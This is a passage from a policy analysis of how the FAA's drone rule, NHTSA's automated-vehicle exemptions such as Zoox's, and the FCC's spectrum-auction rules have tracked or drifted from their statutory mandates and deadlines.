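| Step | Deadline | Date if the FAA had been on time | Actual position |
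|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | | May 16, 2024 | May 16, 2024 |
| Proposed rule | 4 months after enactment | September 16, 2024 | Published August 7, 2025 |
| Final rule | 16 months after the proposal | January 16, 2026 | Due December 7, 2026 |

The proposal was 325 days late, which pushed back the deadline for the final rule by the same amount. If the agency had delayed the proposal until 2030, the final rule would not have been due until 2031 or 2032. Section 930 sets no penalty or fallback for missing either deadline.

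Members of Congress do not seem to have noticed at first that the deadline for the final rule depends on when the FAA publishes the proposed rule. In October 2024, members of both parties on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) wrote to the FAA to complain that it had missed the four-month deadline for the proposed rule. They described the final rule as due 20 months after enactment, but the statute allows 16 months from the proposed rule, which adds up to 20 only if the proposed rule is on time. The FAA's deputy administrator promised the final rule by January 2026, according to Magill, and in July 2026 Commercial UAV News' *Part 108 Proposed Rule Moves Onto Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* still described the statutory deadline as having passed that January. The rule would now be more than ten months late if Congress had set a fixed 20-month deadline,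 but under the statute's wording it is not due until December 7.

The President set a third deadline in an executive order of June 6, 2025, which told the FAA to issue the final rule within 240 days, as appropriate, or by February 1, 2026. The agency missed that date too. This is not drift, because an executive order is not a statute, but the deadline did affect how the agency treated the public. In a September 2025 notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the FAA cited the President's deadline in refusing requests for more time to comment, including one for just ten days. In January 2026 it reopened comments for two weeks anyway, on the most disputed part of the proposal.

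The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for a helicopter industry association, noted that its contents were not yet public. The review normally takes up to 90 days, which ended on October 8, but it can be extended. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the statutory deadline. The White House had by then held it for almost five months.

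### Who gives way

The FAA reopened comments because of a dispute over which aircraft must yield. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a drone flying beyond its operator's sight would have priority over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position. Most aircraft that broadcast use a device called ADS-B Out, which transmits their GPS position, altitude and speed about once a second. Crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports and heliports where they are landing or taking off, in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C), and over the most densely populated areas. According to the trade site DroneXL, the FAA found that more than half of about 3,100 substantive comments concerned this change.

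Drone companies argue that it is hard to detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position, and easier for every aircraft to broadcast. Private pilots reply that many old aircraft cannot reasonably carry the equipment, and that drones, as the newcomers, should be the ones to avoid collisions. Balloons and gliders have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. The FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit on ADS-B, because large numbers of them could clog the frequencies, and the identification signal that drones emit was not designed for pilots to receive. A pilot could therefore have a duty to yield to a drone that they have no reliable way of noticing.

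The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects to a different part of the design. The proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft (those not broadcasting their position) only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues that population density is a sensible measure of the harm a falling drone could do to people but a poor predictor of collisions with other aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over fields where hardly anyone lives. The rule could therefore be too strict over some cities and too lax over farmland.

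Section 930 required the proposal to address the safety of manned aircraft and "consider the maneuverability and technology limitations of certain aircraft, including hot air balloons". Balloons can barely steer, so they are among the aircraft least able to give way. The FAA refused requests for more time, including one from a balloon company. Its proposal would let any pilot keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable beacon that needs no installation. The word "consider" requires little, and an agency that has weighed the problem and proposed a remedy has probably complied. The argument that the FAA fell short of section 930 would be much stronger if the final rule took effect before pilots could buy the beacon.

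### The case for the delay

The best evidence that the FAA needed time comes from auditors who were also critical of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined how drones detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that most of the FAA's waivers relied on drones receiving ADS-B signals, which tell them nothing about an aircraft that is not transmitting. Hills can block the signals and attackers can fake the GPS data behind them. The alternatives have their own weaknesses:

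- cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds;
- microphones pick up wind and traffic;
- ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move.

Much of this comes from interviews with 25 organisations, which GAO does not present as a representative sample. Transportation Department officials agreed, however, that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid collisions. The portable beacon was not ready either. A government test found that its signal weakened depending on where and how it was placed in the cockpit, and an earlier FAA standard for a similar device had produced no products, partly because of development costs.

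GAO made one recommendation, that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones for two-way electronic communication between drones and other aircraft, and the department agreed. The FAA said it had few staff to spare and had assigned them to the Part 108 rule and to waivers. If so, the statutory deadline drew staff away from technology that would make flights under the rule safer.

The FAA also defends its approach more generally. FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) describes a "crawl-walk-run" method, in which small early operations supply the data for wider permission. Flights beyond the pilot's sight did not have to wait for the rule, since the agency had granted more than 1,000 waivers for them by December 2025. But the House members who wrote in 2024 thought the waiver system was unsustainable and that the uncertainty it created held back innovation. CSIS adds that the rule on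 keeping drones in sight limited many of the flights that could have helped most after Hurricane Helene in 2024.

These reasons excuse a slow final rule better than a slow proposal. A proposal binds nobody and is meant to find out what is wrong with the draft. The FAA had been working on the subject since 2021, and in March 2022 its own advisory committee had recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones, so the agency knew which issue would cause trouble. In its favour, it was still testing portable beacons in May and June 2024, and four months was a short time to turn the results into a draft. But if the proposal had appeared in September 2024, or even at the end of that year as the deputy administrator promised, pilots would have raised their objections many months earlier, and the FAA would have had the same 16 months to answer them.

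## Automated vehicle rules at the highway safety agency

Congress has passed no statute on self-driving cars comparable to its drone legislation, which gave the FAA a ban, a list of subjects and several deadlines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also part of the Transportation Department, regulates the cars under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). The baseline for judging drift is therefore the Act's general criteria and the exceptions it allows.

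### Standards, certification and recalls

The Safety Act requires NHTSA to issue safety standards for motor vehicles, and the agency has issued dozens, on parts such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. NHTSA adds in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that the test procedure must be objective and must let a manufacturer check that its vehicle passes. For example, a standard could require a vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance, but not to brake sensibly.

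Objectivity matters because no official approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets every applicable standard, and it could not honestly do so if the result depended on an official's judgement. Section 30112 of the U.S. Code bans making a vehicle for sale, or selling one, if it does not comply, apart from listed exceptions.

NHTSA checks vehicles after they reach the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), an investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months. If the agency finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect, it can require a recall, and the manufacturer must tell owners and pay for the repair. For automated cars, the repair is sometimes a software update.

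The recall power is especially important for automated cars because no standard tests how well software drives. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a company whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the agency is looking at how the cars change lanes and respond to other vehicles and to stationary objects that partly block the lane. NHTSA can act on a defect of this kind without showing that Avride broke a standard.

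### Standards for a driver who isn't there

NHTSA wrote many of its standards for cars with human drivers. Standard 102 requires cars to display the gear positions in the driver's view, because a driver who mistakes the gear can accelerate by accident. Other standards require a hand or foot control for the brakes, a defroster and wipers for the windshield, and a tyre label on the "driver's side". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that the gear display serves no safety purpose in a car that nobody inside can drive, but Section 30112 still bans the sale of a car without the display.

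Most companies running driverless taxis have avoided the problem by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. A car without a steering wheel cannot comply with every standard however well it drives, even though a car with a steering wheel and poor driving software can.

Two bills in the 2017–18 Congress would have adapted the standards to automated cars, but neither became law. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. In a report on the 2024 spending act, the House Appropriations Committee called it critical that NHTSA modernise its rules "in a timely manner" and asked for progress reports twice a year, which NHTSA (2026) has been sending. But the committee's statement does not set a legal deadline, and nothing in the Safety Act requires a standard for automated driving by any date.

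NHTSA asked the public about barriers to automated cars in 2018 and 2019, and about how to judge the safety of automated driving in 2020. In March 2022 it issued a final rule adapting crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted that as the only final rule on automated vehicles, with ten others in progress. Eight years is slow, but it isn't a shortfall on the timing measure because Congress set no deadline.

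### The two exemption powers

A manufacturer whose car cannot comply can ask for an exemption. The Safety Act provides two kinds, which NHTSA calls general and special.

| | General exemption (section 30113) | Special exemption (section 30114(a)) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Sale and other commercial use | Research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display |
| Public comment | Required on each application | Not required |
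| Cap | 2,500 vehicles a year on three of the four grounds | None in the statute |
| Decision | Notice in the Federal Register | Letter to the applicant |

For a general exemption, NHTSA must find that granting it is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. It must also find one of four grounds:

- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply;
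- the exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard;
- it would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety;
- compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

The cap does not apply to hardship cases, but only manufacturers that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year can use that ground. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* limits exemptions to three years for hardship and two years for other grounds. These limits apply to production, so a car built during the exemption period stays exempt for its whole life, subject to the conditions NHTSA attached.

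Before 2026, NHTSA had granted only one general exemption for an automated vehicle, to Nuro in 2020 for a low-speed vehicle. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that the agency had spent years on several other petitions without acting. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* that critics of the delays were right.

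Special exemptions were faster, but until April 2025 NHTSA gave them only to imported vehicles. From 2016 through 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for projects in 31 states. Companies could therefore use this faster process to test prototypes built abroad but not those built in the United States. The restriction came from NHTSA's regulations, which covered only imports, and not from the statute.

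On April 24, 2025, NHTSA's chief counsel announced in an open letter that the agency would consider American-built vehicles too. Its regulations covered only imports, and at the end of July 2026 it was still drafting a proposed rule to add domestic vehicles. The letter is probably not overreach, since the new practice fits the text of section 30114(a) better than the old one did. But NHTSA changed the policy before asking the public about it, and a later chief counsel could withdraw the letter as easily as this one issued it.

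### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox told NHTSA that it had aimed to design the vehicle to comply with all applicable standards, and it self-certified the car. In 2022 the agency began investigating whether that certification was correct. Just Auto reports that NHTSA ended the investigation in 2025 by granting Zoox a special exemption, the first for an American-built automated vehicle. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its cars met all the standards.

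The special exemption did not let Zoox charge for rides, so the company also applied for a general one. NHTSA announced the application in September 2025 and took public comment for a month starting in March 2026, receiving more than a hundred submissions. On July 30, 2026, it granted the exemption, which excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards until July 31, 2028, on the ground that the company's cars are as safe overall as cars that meet the standards (NHTSA 2026). Zoox can make up to 2,500 cars a year under the exemption.

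This ground applies when compliance would prevent a manufacturer from "selling" a vehicle. Zoox has told NHTSA that it keeps its cars instead of selling them, and Carrier Management reports that it may not sell them to the public. NHTSA found that compliance would prevent Zoox from "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" an equally safe car, but the words after "selling" are not in the statute. The agency has a good argument from purpose, because Congress can hardly have meant to let a company sell an unusual car but not operate it itself. A judge, who must now find the best reading of the text, might still not find that argument sufficient.

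Equal safety is also hard to establish. NHTSA can compare the car's brakes, lights and crash protection with those of a compliant car, but the standards do not cover how a human driver behaves, so it cannot compare the driving in the same way. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Carrier Management that Zoox's systems exceed what a compliant vehicle must achieve, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

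NHTSA regulates how Zoox's cars drive by imposing conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main ones. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not operate in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and disclose major software releases. It must also be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

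### Conditions that change after the grant

In the past NHTSA seldom attached conditions to a general exemption, and when it did, they lasted for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has made the conditions for automated vehicles revisable. The published grant contains one permanent condition, which requires the company to follow an "operational authorization". NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant and can replace it later, for instance to let the company serve new cities.

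The agency relies on section 30113, which lets it grant exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate". That phrase does not require the terms to stay fixed, and "appropriate" is the kind of word that leaves the choice to an agency. NHTSA also has a practical reason to change the terms over time, because a company may start with a few slow cars in one district and have much better software two years later. The original conditions would then be too strict or would miss new hazards.

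The weakness is in public participation. Section 30113 requires public comment on an application or a renewal, but does not mention later changes to the terms. NHTSA intends to discuss the conditions with the applicant and will post each new authorization in the public docket, but it has not promised to take public comments first. For example, NHTSA found Zoox's car safe enough while bad weather was off limits. Later letting it drive in snow would change the facts behind that finding, and the public might learn of the change only afterwards.

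Anyone may petition NHTSA to modify or end an exemption, and Zoox must reapply to keep building exempt cars after July 2028. But if Zoox files a complete application at least 60 days before the expiry date, the existing exemption continues until NHTSA decides, and the agency has been slow to make such decisions before.

A day after the Zoox decision, NHTSA issued an interim final rule allowing exemptions to cover vehicles built before the grant. The old regulation limited them to vehicles built on or after the effective date. The rule took effect immediately, and NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period to September 30 at the request of a carmakers' association. The agency says the rule brings the regulation back into line with the discretion the statute gives it.

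### Crash reports by order

NHTSA also collects crash data without a regulation. Since 2021, a standing general order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers fully automated systems and some driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Before the order, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news or the police.

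In April 2025 NHTSA loosened the order's reporting requirements. It lengthened some deadlines, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also stopped collecting some types of crash that, in its experience, seldom led to follow-up. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. From June 2025, when the change took effect, to the end of the year, companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These totals can't show whether automated cars are getting safer or more dangerous, because the definition of a reportable crash changed and the totals don't account for miles driven.

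NHTSA says that its contacts with reporting companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, so the narrowed order still produces enforcement. But the order's legal form offers little protection, since the agency narrowed it without notice and comment and could do so again. The agency is drafting a proposed rule on crash reporting, and a final rule would be harder for a later administration to weaken.

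### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA is granting exemptions while also amending the standards that make them necessary. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes, through ordinary notice and comment, to standards on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tyre labels and brakes. These include three of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption (103, 104 and 135). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces plans to amend four more of the eight, leaving out only the standard on window glass. The agency expects that once these changes are complete, manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions.

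These amendments remove obstacles but include no test of whether a car can drive. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would start work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it also calls competency standards. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that, in response to recent mishaps, the administration wants rules on how the cars behave on the road. In July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards.

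The Safety Act's criteria make it difficult to write a standard for automated driving. A standard needs objective tests that a manufacturer can run for itself, but driving well depends largely on judgement in situations that no test designer listed. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving that instead requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and to show how it manages safety. Someone has to judge whether that argument is good enough, which does not fit easily with the Act's "objective terms" or with self-certification. Covington notes that the regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes a rule of its own.

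A January 2025 executive order also favours removing requirements over adding them, by requiring agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. NHTSA expects the gear-display change to count as deregulatory. A competency standard would presumably count as a new regulation.

### Lawful discretion, or a substitute for standards?

Supporters of the Zoox exemption argue that NHTSA used a power Congress gave it for cases like this one. On this view, a refusal would have required wipers on a windshield that no driver looks through. MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, told the agency that under the Act, vehicles need not strictly comply with existing requirements where another design is equally safe. Several disability organisations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving also supported the application.

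Unions take the opposite view. In *Zoox; Temporary Exemption from Various Requirements* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, objects to "governing by exemption" and asks for enforceable standards made through notice and comment. It quotes NHTSA guidance, which warns that exemptions should not excuse designs merely because compliance would be inconvenient and suggests that a petition for rulemaking may suit a radically different design better. The federation predicts that more companies will apply and that the terms given to Zoox will become the standard in practice. NHTSA was already reviewing an application from another company, Robomart, when it announced the Zoox exemption.

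Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the separate worry that an exemption for a single company favours it over its competitors. A standard would apply to every manufacturer on the same day.

The supporters have the better case on the text. NHTSA published the application, took comments, made the findings and kept to the cap. The doubtful points are narrow, such as the meaning of "selling". The union federation also got versions of several things it had requested as a fallback, including reports on how the cars perform and agency control over where they run, although NHTSA had announced its plan for adjustable conditions long before the comments arrived.

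The union's complaint is stronger as a description of where policy gets made. The Act requires NHTSA to regulate through standards that apply to everyone, and treats exemptions as temporary exceptions. No such standard exists for automated driving, so the conditions in one company's authorization are the most detailed federal rules on the subject. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA plans to use data from Zoox's reports to help develop a national standard. If the agency finishes one within a few years, the exemptions will have been a reasonable way to learn. If it keeps renewing exemptions instead, the cap will limit how many cars each manufacturer can build under them, but nothing in the Act will force the agency to finish the standard.

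### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give NHTSA more specific instructions. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct it to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would require the agency to review its standards every four years and decide each exemption request within one year. A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, introduced after robotaxis delayed emergency crews, would set standard procedures for emergency scenes (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

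The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal highway programmes, has got further than the others, winning approval from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in May 2026. It would require a safety case for automated trucks, but it leaves NHTSA's rules for cars alone because a different committee, Energy and Commerce, oversees that agency. In July, Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that the House would not vote on the bill until after the August recess, with the existing programmes due to expire on September 30. Baker Donelson, writing after the Zoox decision, thought efforts in Congress had stalled. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

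## Spectrum rules at the Federal Communications Commission

In the law on selling radio frequencies, Congress gave the FCC a list of aims that often conflict. By contrast, the Safety Act lists qualities that every vehicle standard must have, and a standard can have all of them at once.

Two transmitters that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so the FCC licenses most commercial users of the radio spectrum. A licence lets a company transmit in a block of frequencies, measured in megahertz (MHz), across a defined area for a fixed term, often 10 to 15 years. The company does not own the frequencies, and the FCC can attach conditions, such as building a network by a certain date. When several applicants want the same licence, the FCC must usually auction it, and it has held such auctions for about 30 years.

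### Aims without a ranking

Section 309(j) of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 309*, governs these auctions. It requires the FCC to "seek to promote" several objectives, including:

- rapid deployment of new technologies and services, including in rural areas;
- competition, by avoiding excessive concentration of licences and spreading them among a wide variety of applicants, including small businesses, rural telephone companies, and businesses owned by women and members of minority groups;
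- recovery for the public of part of the value of the spectrum, and avoidance of "unjust enrichment";
- efficient and intensive use of the spectrum.

Congress did not rank these goals. Selling every licence to the highest bidder would probably recover the most money, but it could also leave a few large carriers with nearly all the licences. In the next paragraph of the section, Congress used a firmer verb and ordered the FCC to "ensure" that small businesses and the other named groups have the opportunity to take part in providing wireless services, though the FCC need only "consider" discounts for them. Congress also barred the FCC from using expected auction revenue to justify assigning a band of frequencies to a particular use.

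In *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025), the FCC says that Congress let it decide how best to balance these aims. That is probably the best reading of the statute, so a court applying *Loper Bright* would mostly ask whether the agency had reasoned properly. This discretion makes it hard to prove that the agency has fallen short on any single aim.

### What a 25 percent credit does

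The FCC helps small firms mainly through the bidding credit, a percentage discount on a winning bid. Suppose a small firm with a 25 percent credit can afford to pay $75 million for a licence, and a national carrier is willing to pay $90 million. Without the credit, the small firm drops out at $75 million and the carrier wins for slightly more. With the credit, the small firm can bid up to $100 million, since 25 percent off $100 million leaves $75 million. The carrier drops out at $90 million, and the small firm wins with a bid just above that and pays about $67.5 million.

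The discount is $22.5 million, but the Treasury loses only about $7.5 million, because the credit also pushed up the bidding. In exchange, the licence goes to a smaller company.

If a second national carrier supplies the small firm's money and will run its network, the amounts are the same but the public gets nothing for the $7.5 million, because the second carrier obtains the frequencies at a discount meant for somebody else. Section 309(j) therefore also requires the FCC to adopt whatever resale restrictions and payment schedules are necessary to prevent unjust enrichment.

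### The 2006 rules against fronts

Early in 2006 Council Tree Communications, an investor in small wireless companies, told the FCC that large carriers were getting bidding credits through small companies. In February the agency proposed to deny credits to firms with a "material relationship" to a large carrier. The Justice Department reported that some small bidders were so closely tied to large carriers that it could not regard them as independent competitors. The FCC wanted the new rules in force for a large auction that summer, so it allowed 14 days for comments and another week for replies.

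The rules it adopted in April went further than Council Tree had asked:

- a firm that leased or resold more than 25 percent of a licence's capacity to one company had to count that company's revenue as its own when claiming a credit;
- a firm that leased or resold more than 50 percent in total could not have a credit at all, whoever its customers were;
- a firm that lost its small-business status had to repay some or all of its credit if this happened within ten years of the auction, where the limit had been five.

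Council Tree sued. In *Council Tree Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the 25 percent rule and struck down the other two because the FCC had not given proper notice of them. The proposal had been about keeping small firms independent of large ones. Under the 50 percent rule, a firm that leased 5.1 percent of its capacity to each of ten tiny companies would have lost its credit, although none of them could control it. The FCC's real purpose was to make credit holders serve the public directly, which the proposal had not mentioned. The FCC had also asked only about the repayment schedule for the new restrictions, then lengthened the schedule for the old ones too. Investors who might have objected in time wrote in afterwards that they would not lock up money for ten years.

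Council Tree also argued that the rules violated section 309(j) itself. The judges rejected this in a footnote. They pointed out that Congress had also ordered rapid deployment, recovery of value, efficient use and the prevention of unjust enrichment, and they could not conclude that the FCC had failed to promote small-business participation "at all". On that approach, an agency breaches one aim in an unranked list only if it more or less abandons that aim.

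In earlier auctions, small businesses had won an average of 70 percent of the licences by value. They won 4 percent in the 2006 auction and 2.6 percent in the next large one, which ran into 2008. The court warned against a simple comparison, because earlier auctions had reserved some licences for small firms and the new rules were meant to shut out fronts. Even a perfect comparison would not have settled whether 4 percent was too low, because Congress had not said how much was enough.

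Council Tree asked the court to cancel the two auctions, which had raised about $33 billion. The judges let the licences stand, though they had been sold under invalid rules, because the winners had done nothing wrong, had invested heavily and were serving customers. Council Tree had gone to court in June 2006, before the first auction, but the judges dismissed that suit as premature because the FCC had not formally answered Council Tree's request to reconsider the rules. The FCC answered in March 2008, after the court had ordered it to say when it would do so, and by then the bidding that Council Tree wanted to stop had taken place.

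### DISH's two small businesses

The next dispute was over fronts of the kind Council Tree had first complained about. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2026) describes the auction, which ended in January 2015 and raised more than $41 billion. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, certified that their revenues were under $15 million and claimed the 25 percent credit. They won 702 of the 1,611 licences sold, with bids of about $13.3 billion, so the credits were worth about $3.3 billion.

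DISH Network, the satellite television company, had supplied about 98 percent of the money for those bids. It held 85 percent of the equity in each company and had contracts to manage the building and running of their networks. Other bidders complained, and in August 2015 the FCC found that DISH controlled both companies in practice and refused the credits.

The two companies could keep the licences if they paid in full. They paid for about 500 and defaulted on 197, including valuable ones in New York, Chicago and Boston. They also sued, and in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the refusal was reasonable but told the FCC to give the companies a chance to loosen DISH's control. They rewrote their agreements, but in 2020 the FCC decided that DISH was still in charge. The court upheld that decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

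By then the FCC could not resell the licences, because its general auction authority had expired on March 9, 2023. Frequencies in some of the country's largest cities thus stayed in its inventory for about a decade, apart from some temporary use by carriers during the pandemic. The FCC was right to refuse the credits, given the goal of preventing unjust enrichment, but the refusal and its aftermath did not promote rapid deployment. The agency might have avoided some of this delay by examining the companies' agreements before the auction, since both had disclosed links to DISH when they applied to bid.

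### Caps, and how to count small businesses

The FCC rewrote its general auction rules later in 2015. It raised the revenue limits so that more firms would qualify, created a 15 percent credit for rural providers, and banned joint bidding and common control of separate bidders. It also required each auction to have a cap of at least $25 million on the total discount a bidder could claim. A firm with a 25 percent credit reaches a $25 million cap once its winning bids total $100 million. Under that cap, Northstar and SNR could have claimed at most $50 million between them.

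Council Tree challenged the 2015 rules and lost in the Third Circuit in 2017. It was a critic of front companies, but during the disputed auction its principals had held an indirect minority stake in the company that controlled Northstar.

In December 2024 Congress ordered the FCC to start reselling the leftover licences within 18 months. The rules it adopted for that auction in July 2025 were these:

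| Bidder | Credit | Limit on average yearly revenue | Cap on total discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small business | 25 percent | $20 million | $25 million |
| Small business | 15 percent | $55 million | $25 million |
| Rural provider | 15 percent | None, but fewer than 250,000 subscribers | $10 million |

The FCC averages revenue over five years instead of three, in line with a 2018 law meant partly to stop firms from timing their revenue to look small. EchoStar, which now owns DISH, must pay any difference between the defaulted bids and the resale prices. It sued in August 2025, arguing that the caps would discourage bidders and so increase the amount it owes. In April 2026 the case was on hold while the two sides negotiated.

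As evidence that the 2015 rules work, the FCC says in *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026) that firms with bidding credits have made up close to half or more of the winners in every auction since. But in 2006 small firms were 57 of the 104 winners and took 4 percent of the licences by value, so small firms can be a large share of the winners and still win very little spectrum.

The count also mixes small businesses with rural providers, who had no credit of their own before 2015. Small businesses alone made up between 18 and 50 percent of qualified bidders in the eight later auctions the FCC lists, compared with 53 percent in the 2014–15 auction (including Northstar and SNR). The later percentages probably understate small-business participation, because a bidder can claim only one kind of credit and some rural providers are small businesses too. The figures don't prove a shortfall, but they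 show that the FCC can choose a measure of success that Congress never specified.

### A duty to consider

Congress can also protect an interest by requiring the agency to consult another official. A 1998 transport law required the FCC to consider, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation, the spectrum needs of intelligent transport systems, through which vehicles exchange warnings with each other and with roadside equipment. The FCC had to complete a rulemaking on the subject by the start of 2000. In 1999 it set aside 75 MHz in the 5.9 GHz band for these systems.

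Twenty years later, few vehicles used the frequencies. In 2020 the FCC moved 45 of the 75 MHz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and left 30 for transport. The Transportation Department had opposed the change, and state highway officials and an industry group sued. In *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. FCC* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. It held that the 1998 law had not taken away the FCC's ordinary power to reassign frequencies, and that the agency had given adequate reasons for thinking 30 MHz was enough.

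This result was possible because Congress had told the agency to consider an interest without saying what it should get, as with the hot air balloons in section 930. The law produced, or at least hastened, the 1999 allocation, but it could not preserve that allocation once the FCC changed its mind, even though the Transportation Department opposed the change.

Congress could have reserved a fixed 75 MHz instead. That would have protected the allocation from the FCC but also kept 45 MHz from Wi-Fi until both chambers agreed to release it. Whether the 2020 decision betrayed the 1998 law or was a sensible adjustment depends largely on whether the transport systems would ever have arrived, and the statute gives no way to decide that.

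### At least 100 megahertz

In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, restored the FCC's general auction power until September 2034. It also ordered the agency to sell licences for at least 300 MHz in that time, including "not less than 100 megahertz" of the upper C-band, the frequencies between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz. The FCC must complete the upper C-band auction by July 4, 2027, two years after the law was enacted.

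Satellites used most of that band to send programmes to television and radio stations. The FCC asked in November 2025 whether it should convert 100 MHz, 180 MHz or something in between. Broadcasters wanted the statutory minimum. The chip maker Qualcomm wanted 180 MHz, and several wireless carriers wanted as much as was technically feasible. SES, the largest satellite operator involved, supported 160 MHz but no more, because it wanted to keep at least 40 MHz for satellite services.

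On July 22, 2026, the FCC chose 160 MHz and kept the top 40 MHz for satellites, with a 20 MHz buffer in between. It reasoned that satellite customers could still get substantially the same service, partly by moving to other frequencies, and that the gap would help protect the radio altimeters that aircraft use just above the band. It also said it had to be as aggressive as possible to reach 300 MHz in time.

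The order satisfies the 100 MHz requirement. Exceeding it by 60 percent is not overreach, because the law requires "not less than" that amount and sets no maximum. A broadcaster that objects to losing frequencies gets little help from the 2025 law. It would have to argue that the FCC misused its older power under section 316 of the Communications Act to modify licences in the public interest, or that the replacement service is not good enough.

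### Did the number prevent drift?

The 100 MHz floor made one kind of shortfall easy to detect. If the FCC had offered 80 MHz, anyone could have seen the breach without having to interpret what Congress wanted, whereas nobody could say whether 30 MHz met the 1998 duty to consider. The floor also meant that broadcasters who might have asked the FCC to leave the band alone had to ask it to stop at 100 MHz instead.

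It is harder to say that the number caused the outcome, because the FCC had opened an inquiry into the upper C-band in February 2025, five months before the law passed, and its leadership wanted to sell more spectrum. A real test would need an agency that did not want to do what the law required. The number may have mattered more as protection against a change of mind, since new commissioners could not drop the auction without breaking the law.

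The number also leaves most decisions to the FCC, as before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026) lists many of them. Winning bidders must reimburse an estimated $4 billion to $5 billion in moving costs and pay satellite operators up to $6.3 billion more for leaving on time, of which $5.6 billion would go to SES, so they will presumably offer less to the Treasury. The FCC kept the 15 and 25 percent credits but not the 35 percent credit for the smallest firms. It also rejected a reserve for rural bidders and a window for tribes to take licences over their own lands before the auction. All of these decisions fall under the unranked aims, where the FCC has as much discretion as it had in 2006.

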